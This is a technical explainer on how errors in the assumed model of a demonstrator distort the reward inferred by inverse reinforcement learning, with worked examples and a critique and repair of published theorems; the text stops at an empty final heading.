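# How small errors in the model of a demonstrator affect the reward inferred from behaviour

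## What does it mean for reward inference to be sensitive to its model of the demonstrator?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for inferring what someone wants from what they do. The person or animal observed is the demonstrator, who might be a driver, a video game player or an animal under study. The method represents the demonstrator's wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible action in each situation, and looks for the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour. When the aim is only to copy the demonstrator, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is the real one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from the more demanding use of learning the demonstrator's actual preferences.

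Behaviour is evidence of what someone wants only given an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. A person who walks to a café and finds it closed probably wanted a coffee, but a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. Such an assumption is called a demonstrator model, and it specifies how the demonstrator would act under each possible reward. Nobody has an exact model of human beings, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, expect that nobody ever will. In practice, then, it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward or one that has little to do with the true reward.

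### Rewards, policies and models

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the demonstrator takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities make up the transition model. The action earns a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. (Some authors let the reward depend on s' as well.)

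A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the total discounted reward that someone following π can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the same total for someone who takes action a first and follows π afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) max_a' Q*(s',a')

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward r, while inverse reinforcement learning infers r from a policy by inverting a model of the demonstrator. Most of the literature uses one of three demonstrator models.

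The optimality model has the demonstrator take only actions that maximise Q*. A single mistake refutes it. The Boltzmann-rational model allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(βQ*(s,a'))

The number β sets the noise. Near zero the demonstrator acts almost at random, and as β grows they approach optimality.

The maximum causal entropy model has the demonstrator maximise discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a weight α times the entropy of the policy in each state, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting policy for α = 1. For general α it is:

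V_soft(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α)

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_soft(s')

π(a|s) = exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))/α)

This is the Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum in place of the hard one. With α = 1/β, the two noisy models agree when there is only one decision to make, but they can differ over a sequence of decisions. A Boltzmann-rational traveller values each train route as if they would make no later mistakes, and adds noise only to the choice. The soft values favour routes that leave room for error, so a direct train can have a higher value than a slightly faster journey with connections the traveller might miss. Hong and colleagues also call the soft version "Boltzmann rational", which can confuse readers comparing the papers.

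To fit any of these to data, a learner usually limits the reward to a family r(s,a;θ), where the reward parameters θ are a short list of numbers. Given n observed state-action pairs, it picks the θ that makes them most probable under the assumed model π̃:

θ̃ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ_t −log π̃(a_t|s_t;θ)

This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and Gleave and Toyer prove that maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a case of it. The randomness gives every action some positive probability, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model.

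### Two options and one number

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between options A and B, and A is worth θ more to them than B. With β = 1, both noisy models give the probability of choosing A as the logistic function:

σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

If the person picks A in 731 of 1,000 choices, the likelihood is highest where σ(θ) = 0.731. The learner solves this for θ = log(0.731/0.269) and infers a reward gap of about 1.0.

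Now suppose the learner's model is slightly wrong. In 2% of choices the person isn't paying attention and picks at random, so the true probability of A is 0.98σ(θ) + 0.01. This is within one percentage point of σ(θ) for every θ. The learner doesn't account for these random choices and still infers θ by inverting σ.

| True gap θ | Share choosing A, assumed model | Share choosing A, true model | Inferred gap |
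|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 4.08 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98.97% | 4.56 |

The error in the inferred gap is trivial when the person mildly prefers A to B. It grows without limit as the preference gets stronger, because the inferred gap can never exceed log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The learner still infers that A is better than B. But suppose it has learned elsewhere that a third option, C, is worth 6 more than B. If A is actually worth 8 more than B, the learner will wrongly choose C over A.

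The pattern follows from the slope of the inverse of σ: a small change in p moves the inferred θ by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, which is about 5 at p = 0.73 and about 100 at p = 0.99. Where σ is nearly flat, very different rewards produce nearly the same behaviour, so an error of one percentage point in the behaviour can make one reward look like another. If the person's gap and the learner's estimate are both limited to between −3 and 3, the slope stays below about 22, and a one-point model error shifts the estimate by at most about 0.22.

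Some model errors only rescale the inferred reward. If the person's noise setting is β = 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers 2θ instead of θ. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about wrong noise levels for soft-optimal demonstrators in general. The distance between the true and inferred parameters could be enormous, but rescaling doesn't change which policies the reward favours. This is one reason Skalse and Abate prefer a distance based on those policies.

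### The question, stated precisely

The learner assumes the demonstrator follows model f, but the demonstrator's true model is g. Any difference between f and g is misspecification. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification and distinguishes it from statistical misspecification, where the learner's function class is too narrow to represent its target. If the true reward is R*, then with unlimited data the learner observes the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*).

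In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call g a δ-perturbation of f if the policies f(R) and g(R) are at most δ apart for every reward R. How far apart can R_h and R* be when this holds?

The policy f(R_h) equals g(R*), and g(R*) is within δ of f(R*), so f(R_h) and f(R*) are within δ of each other. Whether R_h can be far from R* therefore depends only on whether the assumed model f maps distant rewards to nearly identical policies. Skalse and Abate call f "ε/δ-separating" if rewards more than ε apart always give policies more than δ apart. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the inferred reward to stay within ε of the true reward under every δ-perturbation of f whose policies f could also have produced.

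They also note that separation is a continuity condition on the inverse of f. This is different from continuity of f itself, which only requires that a small change in the reward makes a small change in behaviour. The logistic function, for example, is continuous. Its inverse is also continuous at every p strictly between 0 and 1, but no single δ keeps the error below a given ε across the whole range. A useful guarantee requires uniform continuity of the inverse, because the true reward isn't known in advance.

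### What counts as a slightly wrong model

The answer also depends on how one measures the gap between policies. For two probability distributions p and q over actions, three measures are common. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p,q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

It equals the largest disagreement between p and q about the probability of any event. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squared differences, and for whole policies the sum runs over every state and action. The KL divergence works with ratios:

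KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The KL divergence from p to q is zero when the two are equal, generally changes if they are swapped, and is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, which is at most √(KL/2), but a small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence. For the inattentive chooser, the total variation between the true and assumed models is never more than 0.01. The KL divergence from true to assumed is about 0.025 at θ = 8 and grows without limit as θ rises, because the assumed probability of choosing B approaches zero while the person still chooses B about 1% of the time. Whether the learner's model is only "slightly" wrong for someone with very strong preferences therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

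Hong and colleagues first measure the model's error as the KL divergence between its predicted policy and the demonstrator's true policy. This suits maximum likelihood, which, given plentiful data, picks the reward parameters θ whose predicted policy has the smallest KL divergence from the observed behaviour, averaged over the states visited. They define two versions. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all reward parameters. The weighted divergence uses only the true parameters θ* and averages over the states the demonstrator visits, so it never exceeds the worst-case divergence. Their instability theorem holds even when the worst-case divergence is tiny, and their stability theorem needs only the weighted one.

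### Sensitivity and ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning has a separate, older and better-known difficulty, which is that several rewards can fit the same behaviour perfectly even when the model of the demonstrator is exactly right. The reward is then not identifiable. In the two-option example, adding 5 to the worth of both A and B changes nothing observable, so only the difference between their worths is identifiable.

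Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already treated this as a key issue, under the name of degeneracy. For an optimal demonstrator it is severe, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so explains anything. Noise helps, because the frequencies of the mistakes carry information about how much worse the other actions were, but it doesn't remove the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what remains under the maximum causal entropy model. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state whatever. Then the reward

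r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s')

produces exactly the policy π. The count of unknowns agrees. With n states and k actions the reward has nk numbers, the policy supplies n(k−1) independent ones, and n stay free. The terms in v are an instance of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward for some function Φ and leaves the ranking of policies as it was, so this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

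Neither unidentifiability nor sensitivity to the demonstrator model implies the other. The gap θ is identifiable, but at θ = 8 its estimate is very sensitive to the model. For mild preferences the estimated gap is quite stable, even though the separate worths of A and B are unidentifiable. The two problems also need different remedies. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant. More observations of the inattentive chooser, however, only make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate, and because some θ fits the choices perfectly, the data don't reveal the error.

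Hong and colleagues set aside the question of identifiability by assuming that a unique θ* fits best, which they admit is a strong assumption. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They avoid it by treating two rewards as equivalent when they rank all policies in the same order.

### Where the worry came from

Steinhardt and Evans discuss the practical problem in a 2017 essay. In one example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the end. They ran the inference with two models, one that treats Alice as optimal apart from random noise and another that allows that she may also give too much weight to the present. After six days of waiting, the first model gives near certainty that she doesn't care about the task, while the second never does. When Alice does the work, the first model can only account for the whole sequence as noise,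 and its estimate of how much she cares, which had fallen while she waited, jumps back to roughly where it began.

Alice's procrastination is not a small departure from the optimal model, so the example shows that bias matters but not that slight bias does. Steinhardt and Evans's other example comes closer to showing this. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their days correctly. A learner with the right goal but a few minor errors in its account of how the work leads there could easily do worse, in which case the wrong reward fits the data better. This is a failure of separation, because two very different rewards produce almost the same behaviour, but only when the difference is averaged over days. A worst-case measure would detect the difference on day 100. Steinhardt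 and Evans consider the reply that in real life the details of how someone studies would reveal the goal. They accept that this is reasonable, but point to language modelling, where simple word-sequence models had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

Learning the demonstrator model from the same behaviour as the reward can't solve this problem on its own, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows. The paper models a person as a reward and a "planner" that turns rewards into policies. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that outputs the policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward, and whatever a machine then does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

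Preferring simple explanations, the standard remedy for this sort of problem, backfires here. A planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, takes little more to describe than the policy itself, while a faithful account of human biases and wants takes a good deal more. One can also take any sensible pair, flip the sign of the reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of what it receives. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple, but its reward is the reverse of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and there is no settled account of which languages are reasonable. The first result has no such gap. Unlike with ordinary ambiguity, watching the person in more environments doesn't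 necessarily help. Some information about the planner or the reward has to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and a demonstrator model such as Boltzmann rationality is one example.

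## Can a tiny model error produce a completely wrong reward?

A tiny model error can produce a completely wrong reward if someone is free to choose both the error and the data. Hong and colleagues presented a theorem showing this at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. In their construction, the assumed model of the demonstrator is almost exactly right for every possible reward, yet the learner infers reward parameters that are about as wrong as the allowed range permits. How worrying this result is depends on the details of the proof.

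### The theorem

The theorem concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, so a policy gives each action a probability density instead of a probability. Write π*(a|s;θ) for the true model and π̃(a|s;θ) for the assumed one. The learner infers θ̃ from n state-action pairs (s_t, a_t) by maximum likelihood under π̃. The same method under π* would give θ*, which counts as the correct answer.

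For any ε > 0, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a problem, a dataset and a pair of models for which

KL(π*(·|s;θ) ‖ π̃(·|s;θ)) < ε for every s and every θ

and yet the squared error ‖θ* − θ̃‖² is comparable to the squared diameter of the parameter set (the diameter is the largest distance between any two points in the set). The dataset doesn't look suspicious either. Every a_t is the action that the demonstrator is most likely to take in s_t.

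### How the construction works

The construction uses θ̃, which is computed from the data and the assumed model, and a θ* chosen far from it. For every θ other than θ*, the true model is identical to the assumed one. At θ*, the true model has density H in a narrow interval of width δ around each observed action, and slightly lower density than the assumed model everywhere else, so that the total probability is still 1. H must be greater than any density the assumed model gives to any action under any parameters.

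Under the true model, each observed action now has density H at θ* and a lower density at every other θ, so θ* is the best fit. The assumed model has not changed, so its best fit to the same data is still θ̃, a completely different reward.

It remains to check that the models are close. In any one state, the spikes hold a total probability of at most nHδ. Inside them, the log of the ratio between the true and assumed densities is at most log(H/p), where p is the lowest density that the assumed model gives near the observed actions at θ*. Outside them the true density is below the assumed one, which can only reduce the KL divergence. So

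KL(π* ‖ π̃) ≤ nHδ log(H/p)

The divergence is below ε whenever δ is smaller than ε/(nH log(H/p)). This bound is of order ε/n because H and p can stay fixed as the intervals get narrower.

The trick works because the likelihood depends on the density exactly at the observed actions, while the KL divergence depends on probability, which is density times width. Narrowing the spikes shrinks their probability toward zero without changing their height. Statisticians call a closely related construction Bayesian brittleness.

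The argument needs the assumed densities to be bounded. If they had no upper limit, no H would be high enough. If the density at θ* were zero around an observed action, any spike there would make the KL divergence infinite. A Boltzmann-rational model with bounded rewards and a bounded range of actions has neither problem.

### One turn of a dial

Hong and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bandit, which is a decision problem with only one state, and a single observed action. To put numbers on such a case, suppose that a person sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, with reward

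r(a;θ) = a^θ (1−a)^(1−θ)

The reward is highest at a = θ, so θ is the person's favourite setting. At θ = 1 the reward is a, and at θ = 0 it is 1 − a. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so it models the density of each setting as proportional to exp(r(a;θ)).

The person sets the dial to 0.99. Under the assumed model, the density of this setting rises steadily from 0.59 at θ = 0 to 1.57 at θ = 1, so the learner infers that θ is 1.

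Now suppose the person's true θ is 0 and they slightly favour settings very close to 0.99. In a narrow interval there, the true density is 2 instead of 0.59. For any other θ, the person would follow the assumed model exactly. The density in the assumed model never exceeds 1.58, so this person is more likely to choose a setting in that interval than in any other interval of the same width, and a learner with the true model who saw such a setting would infer θ = 0.

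| Width of interval | Choices in interval, assumed model | Choices in interval, true model | KL divergence | True θ | Inferred θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.59% | 2% | 0.0105 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.059% | 0.2% | 0.0010 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0059% | 0.02% | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

The model error falls towards zero down the table, while the error in θ stays at its maximum. Total variation also shrinks, from about 0.014 in the top row to 0.00014 in the bottom row, so using another common measure of the gap between policies would not change the result.

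The error is just as bad on the kind of policy-based measure that Skalse and Abate prefer. The rewards a and 1 − a rank the settings in opposite orders, so a machine that acted on the inferred reward would turn the dial to the setting the person likes least.

### How large the error has to be

Hong and colleagues put the guaranteed squared error at half the squared diameter of the parameter set, which is slightly too strong. If the set has diameter D, then for any θ̃ it contains a point at least D/2 away (or arbitrarily close to D/2 away, if the set excludes its boundary), which gives a squared error of D²/4. An error of D²/2 would require a point about 0.71D away, which may not exist. The mistake comes from a line in the proof that mixes squared and unsquared distances.

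The dial example shows that a quarter of the squared diameter is the largest lower bound on the squared error that holds for every dataset. If the person sets the dial to 0.5, the reward is 0.5 whatever θ is, and the best fit is θ̃ = ½. Every θ* between 0 and 1 is within ½ of that, so the squared error can't exceed ¼. If the person sets the dial to 0.99 instead, the squared error is 1, the full squared diameter. Someone who can choose the dataset can therefore get a squared error above a quarter. The theorem's main conclusion still holds after this correction.

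The paper's abstract describes the errors in the inferred reward as "arbitrarily large", but an error can't be larger than the range of parameters the learner searches. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe the result more carefully as "almost arbitrarily large errors" in problems with continuous actions.

### Would anyone ever see such a dataset?

The proof starts with the data and then constructs a demonstrator with quirks at exactly the actions in the data. If the demonstrator came first and then acted, the actions in the data would almost never match its quirks so exactly.

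In the middle row of the table, the person sets the dial inside the interval once in 500 choices. With a spike of this height, the probability inside can be at most about twice the KL divergence, so a smaller model error makes a choice inside the spike less likely. Suppose the learner had seen ten settings, all near the top of the dial, with a spike around each. To keep the KL divergence near 0.001, the ten spikes together could contain only about 0.2% of the probability. The chance of ten independent choices all landing in them would be around 1 in 10^27.

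This is consistent with the condition that every observed action is the most likely one, because the most likely outcome can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it. Similarly, the spikes are the highest points of the density but contain almost none of the probability. A demonstrator who always took their most likely action would produce the dataset in the theorem, but their behaviour would be deterministic, and its KL divergence from the assumed model would be infinite.

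People's behaviour can have spikes, as when someone setting a thermostat only chooses whole degrees. But such spikes hold most of the probability, so a smooth model that ignores them is far from the truth in KL divergence. The theorem needs spikes with high density but so little total probability that a model can ignore them and still be close to the truth in KL divergence.

The one-choice example also needs care because the learner can make the same mistake with a perfect model. A person with θ = 0 who follows the assumed model exactly, with no spike, will sometimes set the dial near 0.99, where the density is 0.59, and the learner will then infer θ = 1. Adding the spike makes the mistake a model error, because a learner with the true model would then infer the correct θ from the same choice.

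Requiring the true model to be continuous in θ doesn't exclude the construction. The spike currently appears only at θ* = 0, so someone with θ = 0.001 would have no special liking for 0.99. But the spike could instead fade gradually as θ moves away from 0, and the true model would still favour θ = 0.

### What more data does

The theorem holds for any number of observations n, so in that sense more data gives no protection. Given a thousand observations, one can still put a spike around each, but the spikes must be about a thousand times narrower than for a single observation.

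However, more data can largely correct the error if the demonstrator stays the same. Suppose the person with θ = 0 and a narrow spike at 0.99 keeps setting the dial. Their first choice favoured θ = 1 over θ = 0 by 0.98 in log-likelihood, but each further choice favours θ = 0 by 0.16 on average, so about six more choices cancel the first. With unlimited data, the learner infers a θ below 0.01 even with the widest spike in the table.

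The general reason is that, with plentiful data, maximum likelihood picks the θ̃ whose predicted policy has the smallest KL divergence from the true behaviour. The policy predicted at θ* has a divergence of at most ε, so the policy predicted at θ̃ does too. Both policies are therefore within √(ε/2) of the true behaviour in total variation, and within √(2ε) of each other, which is about 0.045 for ε = 0.001. The assumed model's policies for θ = 0 and θ = 1 are 0.24 apart, too far for any learner with plentiful data to confuse them.

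*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a finite-sample bound on the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the gap between distributions) between the true and the fitted behaviour. When the data come from the real demonstrator, this distance is, with high probability, at most twice the model's misspecification, plus an allowance for imperfect optimisation and some terms that vanish as n grows. The paper measures misspecification with a Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but stricter, and which is also small for the dial. In the top row of the table, the KL divergence is about 0.01 and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 0.03.

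These guarantees cover behaviour, and they extend to the reward only when the assumed model is separating, meaning that distant rewards give clearly different policies. The model of the dial is separating, which is why its problems disappear after a few genuine observations.

### Finite actions, and other ways to rule out spikes

With a finite number of actions, the spikes can't be arbitrarily narrow. Suppose the dial has ten positions, each covering a tenth of the range. The assumed model gives the top position a probability of 0.061 if θ = 0 and 0.151 if θ = 1. If the true model differs from the assumed one only at θ = 0, it has to raise the 0.061 above 0.151 for θ = 0 to become the best explanation of a choice of the top position. That requires a KL divergence of at least 0.051. If the true model also differs at other values of θ, the minimum divergence falls to about 0.011, but it can't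 reach zero. With 100 positions, the 0.051 falls to 0.0057, and in the limit of continuous actions the required divergence falls to zero.

Limiting how steeply the densities can change between actions has a similar effect, because a tall spike must then have a minimum width. So does a stricter definition of a small model error. If the true and assumed densities are within 1% of each other at every action, the average log-likelihood of any dataset differs by at most about 0.01 between the two models. The two learners can then disagree only about parameters that fit the data almost equally well.

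Another way to avoid this problem is to make assumptions about the kind of mistake the demonstrator makes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for a misspecified demonstrator only if their behaviour is exactly what some nearby reward would produce under the learner's model. No reward in the dial's family produces a spike, so this assumption excludes the construction. It also excludes many ordinary human biases, which is a lot to give up to avoid such a rare case.

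Skalse and Abate prove that tiny changes in the policy can still lead to very large errors in the reward when states and actions are finite, though for a different reason. Two rewards can rank all policies in opposite orders but assign them such similar values that the demonstrator behaves almost identically under either. Unlimited data doesn't help, because the weakness is in the assumed model itself.

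### How much weight to give a worst case

Hong and colleagues consider their counterexample unlikely to arise in practice because its biases are adversarial, and people don't tailor their irrationality to the actions a learner records. The paper's abstract calls it "arguably more important" that, under reasonable assumptions, the reward error stays in proportion to the model error, which is the subject of the paper's positive theorem.

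The designers of a powerful system that will act on the inferred reward would like to know that the reward is roughly right, and knowing that a large error is unlikely may not be good enough. For a related reason, Skalse and Abate define robustness by the worst case. They count a model as non-robust if the learner might badly confuse a single pair of rewards, even if most pairs cause no trouble. They think this makes sense for anyone who doesn't want to make assumptions about the true reward. They argue that if even mild misspecification rules out any guarantee, it may be prohibitively difficult to ensure that inverse reinforcement learning works reliably in the real world.

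This is a fair argument for worst-case guarantees, but a weak one for requiring a guarantee that holds for every possible dataset. Such a guarantee would fail even with a perfect model, since a perfectly modelled person with θ = 0 can still set the dial to 0.99. No method of learning from noisy behaviour could meet that standard. A reasonable guarantee for a safety argument would cover every demonstrator close to the assumed model, and would hold with high probability over the data such a demonstrator would produce. The theorem doesn't show that this is impossible.

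Skalse and Abate's definition comes closer to that standard, because it assumes that the learner sees the demonstrator's exact policy and takes the worst case only over rewards and true models. They also describe a more lenient version for when something is known about which rewards are likely. It requires robustness only within a set of rewards that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the learner also picks its answer from that set. In both versions, unlucky data cannot be the cause of a large error.

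## When does a small model error guarantee a small reward error?

A small model error guarantees a small reward error when the learner's likelihood has a sharp enough peak. Hong and colleagues state a theorem to this effect. Their published proof has a gap, but for learners with unlimited data, a short argument closes it under a weaker assumption than the original.

### The theorem

The assumption concerns log π̃(a|s;θ), the log-probability (or log-density) that the assumed model gives to an action. Hong and colleagues require it to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with some constant c > 0. For every state and action, the function must curve downward as θ moves in any direction, with a second derivative no higher than −c. Their Theorem 3 then bounds the squared error in the inferred parameters:

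E‖θ* − θ̃‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s KL(π*(·|s;θ*) ‖ π̃(·|s;θ*))

The right-hand side averages the KL divergence over the states the demonstrator visits. Because the left-hand side is a squared error, the error itself shrinks only with the square root of the divergence.

Under plain log-concavity, an action that is likely under two different rewards can't be unlikely under the reward halfway between them. Strong log-concavity also requires the likelihood to fall away from its peak at least as fast as a bell curve with variance 1/c, so two distant rewards can't explain the same behaviour almost equally well. The KL divergence between the assumed model's policies at θ and θ' must be at least (c/2)‖θ − θ'‖². This is the kind of separation condition Skalse and Abate use, with an explicit rate.

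The dial model in the previous section fails the test because the log-density of the setting 0.99 curves steeply upward near θ = 1.

### What θ* stands for

The theorem also assumes that exactly one θ* fits best. As in the instability theorem, θ* is the best fit to the observed dataset under the true model, so it may differ from what the demonstrator wants.

Suppose the dial has no end stops, and the assumed model says that the person draws each setting a from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The log-density is −(a − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so its second derivative is −1 for every a and θ, and c = 1. The learner's best estimate of θ is the average of the observed settings. If the model is exactly right, the KL divergence is zero, but an estimate from ten observations still has an expected squared error of 0.1 relative to the person's real favourite setting. The error relative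 to the dataset's θ* is zero, because a learner with the true model would average the same ten numbers.

Defining θ* this way leaves out the sampling error, so the theorem can at most cover the additional error from using the wrong model. If θ* meant the person's real favourite setting, the bound would be false for any finite dataset, since the right-hand side is zero here and the left-hand side is 1/n.

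### The gap in the proof

The proof also needs θ* to be the source of the data. To see where this matters, write G(θ) for the average over the observed actions of log(π*(a_t|s_t;θ)/π̃(a_t|s_t;θ)). On the given dataset, θ̃ is the best fit under the assumed model and θ* is the best fit under the true one. Together with the curvature assumption, this gives

(c/2)‖θ* − θ̃‖² ≤ G(θ*) − G(θ̃)

If the demonstrator's parameters are θ*, the expected value of G(θ*) is the KL divergence in the theorem. The expected value of G(θ̃) would be a KL divergence only if the actions came from a demonstrator with parameters θ̃. Because they come from one with parameters θ*, G(θ̃) can be negative. The published proof wrongly treats G(θ̃) as a KL divergence. If it were one, it could never be negative, so it could only lower the right-hand side, and the theorem would follow.

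This happens with an ordinary bias, such as a person always aiming 0.2 above their favourite setting. With plentiful data, the learner infers θ̃ = θ* + 0.2. The observed settings centre on θ̃, as the assumed model predicts for someone whose favourite is θ̃. For that same person, the true model predicts settings centred 0.2 higher. The assumed model therefore fits the data better at θ̃ than the true model does, so G(θ̃) is −0.02, while the KL divergence between the two models at θ̃ is +0.02. The theorem's bound still holds in this example, but the proof doesn't establish it.

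### A repair for unlimited data

The following derivation, made here and not in the paper, assumes unlimited observations of a demonstrator whose real parameters are θ*. Let K(θ) be the KL divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour to the assumed model's policy at θ, averaged over the states visited. The expected log-likelihood of the behaviour under the assumed model is

L(θ) = E[log π̃(a|s;θ)] = −K(θ) − H

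where H is the entropy of the behaviour, which doesn't depend on θ. The learner picks the θ̃ that maximises L. Suppose that L curves downward by at least c in every direction, and that the parameter set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving from the peak at θ̃ to θ* then lowers L by at least (c/2)‖θ* − θ̃‖², so

(c/2)‖θ* − θ̃‖² ≤ L(θ̃) − L(θ*) = K(θ*) − K(θ̃) ≤ K(θ*)

Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound in the theorem. Here θ* represents the demonstrator's true reward, and there is no sampling error.

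Only the assumed model needs the curvature. The true model matters only through the behaviour it produces at θ*, not the behaviour it would produce under other rewards. The curvature has to hold only on average over the demonstrator's states and actions, whereas Hong and colleagues require it in every state and for every action. The bound excludes K(θ̃), the part of the model error that remains even under the best-fitting reward.

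The repair depends on unlimited data. Curvature in the assumed model doesn't protect against a hand-picked dataset, because the spikes from the instability theorem also work on the bell curve. Suppose θ ranges from −3 to 3 and the learner sees the single setting 3. A person with θ = −3 has a very narrow spike at 3, with density 0.5, and people with any other θ follow the assumed model exactly. The bell curve never rises above 0.4, so a learner with the true model would infer −3, while the actual learner infers 3. The KL divergence can be arbitrarily small. Requiring the true model to be log-concave as well would exclude this person, but only by restricting how they would behave if they wanted other things.

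Finite data add a sampling error, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds for maximum causal entropy models whose rewards are linear in θ. If the number of trajectories n is large enough, the squared distance between the estimate and the unlimited-data answer θ̃, weighted by the curvature, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n with high probability. The bound holds even if no reward in the family explains the demonstrator. The total error is therefore at most √(2K(θ*)/c) plus a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. The paper also proves that no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate when the model is exactly right and the transitions are deterministic.

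### Single choices

The simplest case is a person who makes one-step choices under a softmax model with β = 1 and linear rewards, r(s,a;θ) = θ·φ(s,a). The features φ(s,a) are a list of measurable properties of the option, such as its price and how long it takes. The log-probability of an action is

log π̃(a|s;θ) = θ·φ(s,a) − log Σ_a' exp(θ·φ(s,a'))

The term θ·φ(s,a) is linear in θ, so all the curvature comes from the logarithm of the sum. The matrix of second derivatives of this logarithm is the covariance of the features when actions follow π̃(·|s;θ). A covariance matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, so log-concavity always holds here. Strong log-concavity requires the features to vary enough, in every direction θ can move, among the actions the person has a real chance of choosing.

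For two options whose worths differ by θ, the curvature is the slope of the logistic function, σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). It is 0.25 when the person is indifferent but close to zero for the strong preferences that caused problems in the earlier two-option example, so no positive c works for all θ. The curvature also vanishes in the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from their wins and losses, as the gap between two scores grows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) works around this by measuring the error through a substitute function of the gap.

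The more usual solution is to limit the rewards. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) limits every reward to between −B and B in a model of people ranking several options. It proves that the log-loss is strongly convex with constant e^(−4B)/2, relative to the spread of the features. This constant is about 0.009 for B = 1 and 0.000003 for B = 3. The actual curvature can be much higher, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the model allows stronger preferences.

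Limiting the rewards doesn't make the original assumption hold, because a single state usually has too few actions to give information about every reward parameter. Suppose a traveller has one reward parameter for time and one for money. On some days they choose between two trains that differ only in speed, and on others between two that differ only in price. A choice between the fast train and the slow one reveals nothing about how much they care about money, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The same is true for time when the trains differ only in price, so strong log-concavity fails in both states. But if the two kinds of day are equally common, the average curvature at θ = 0 is 0.125 in both directions, and the repaired argument works.

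This limit applies to any smooth demonstrator model with finitely many actions, and it follows from a standard identity. The downward curvature of log π̃(a|s;θ), averaged over the model's own actions, equals the covariance of the slopes of the log-probabilities with respect to θ. These slopes average to zero, so with k actions they span at most k − 1 directions. A model with five actions per state can therefore satisfy Hong and colleagues' assumption only if the reward has four parameters or fewer. Continuous actions avoid this limit, which is why the bell curve could have c = 1 everywhere.

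A matrix version of the repair also gives each direction its own bound, 2K(θ*)/λ, where λ is the guaranteed curvature in that direction. The constant c is the smallest λ. If the traveller rarely faces a trade-off involving price, a slightly wrong model may badly distort how much they seem to care about money while leaving the estimated value of their time nearly right.

### Sequences of choices

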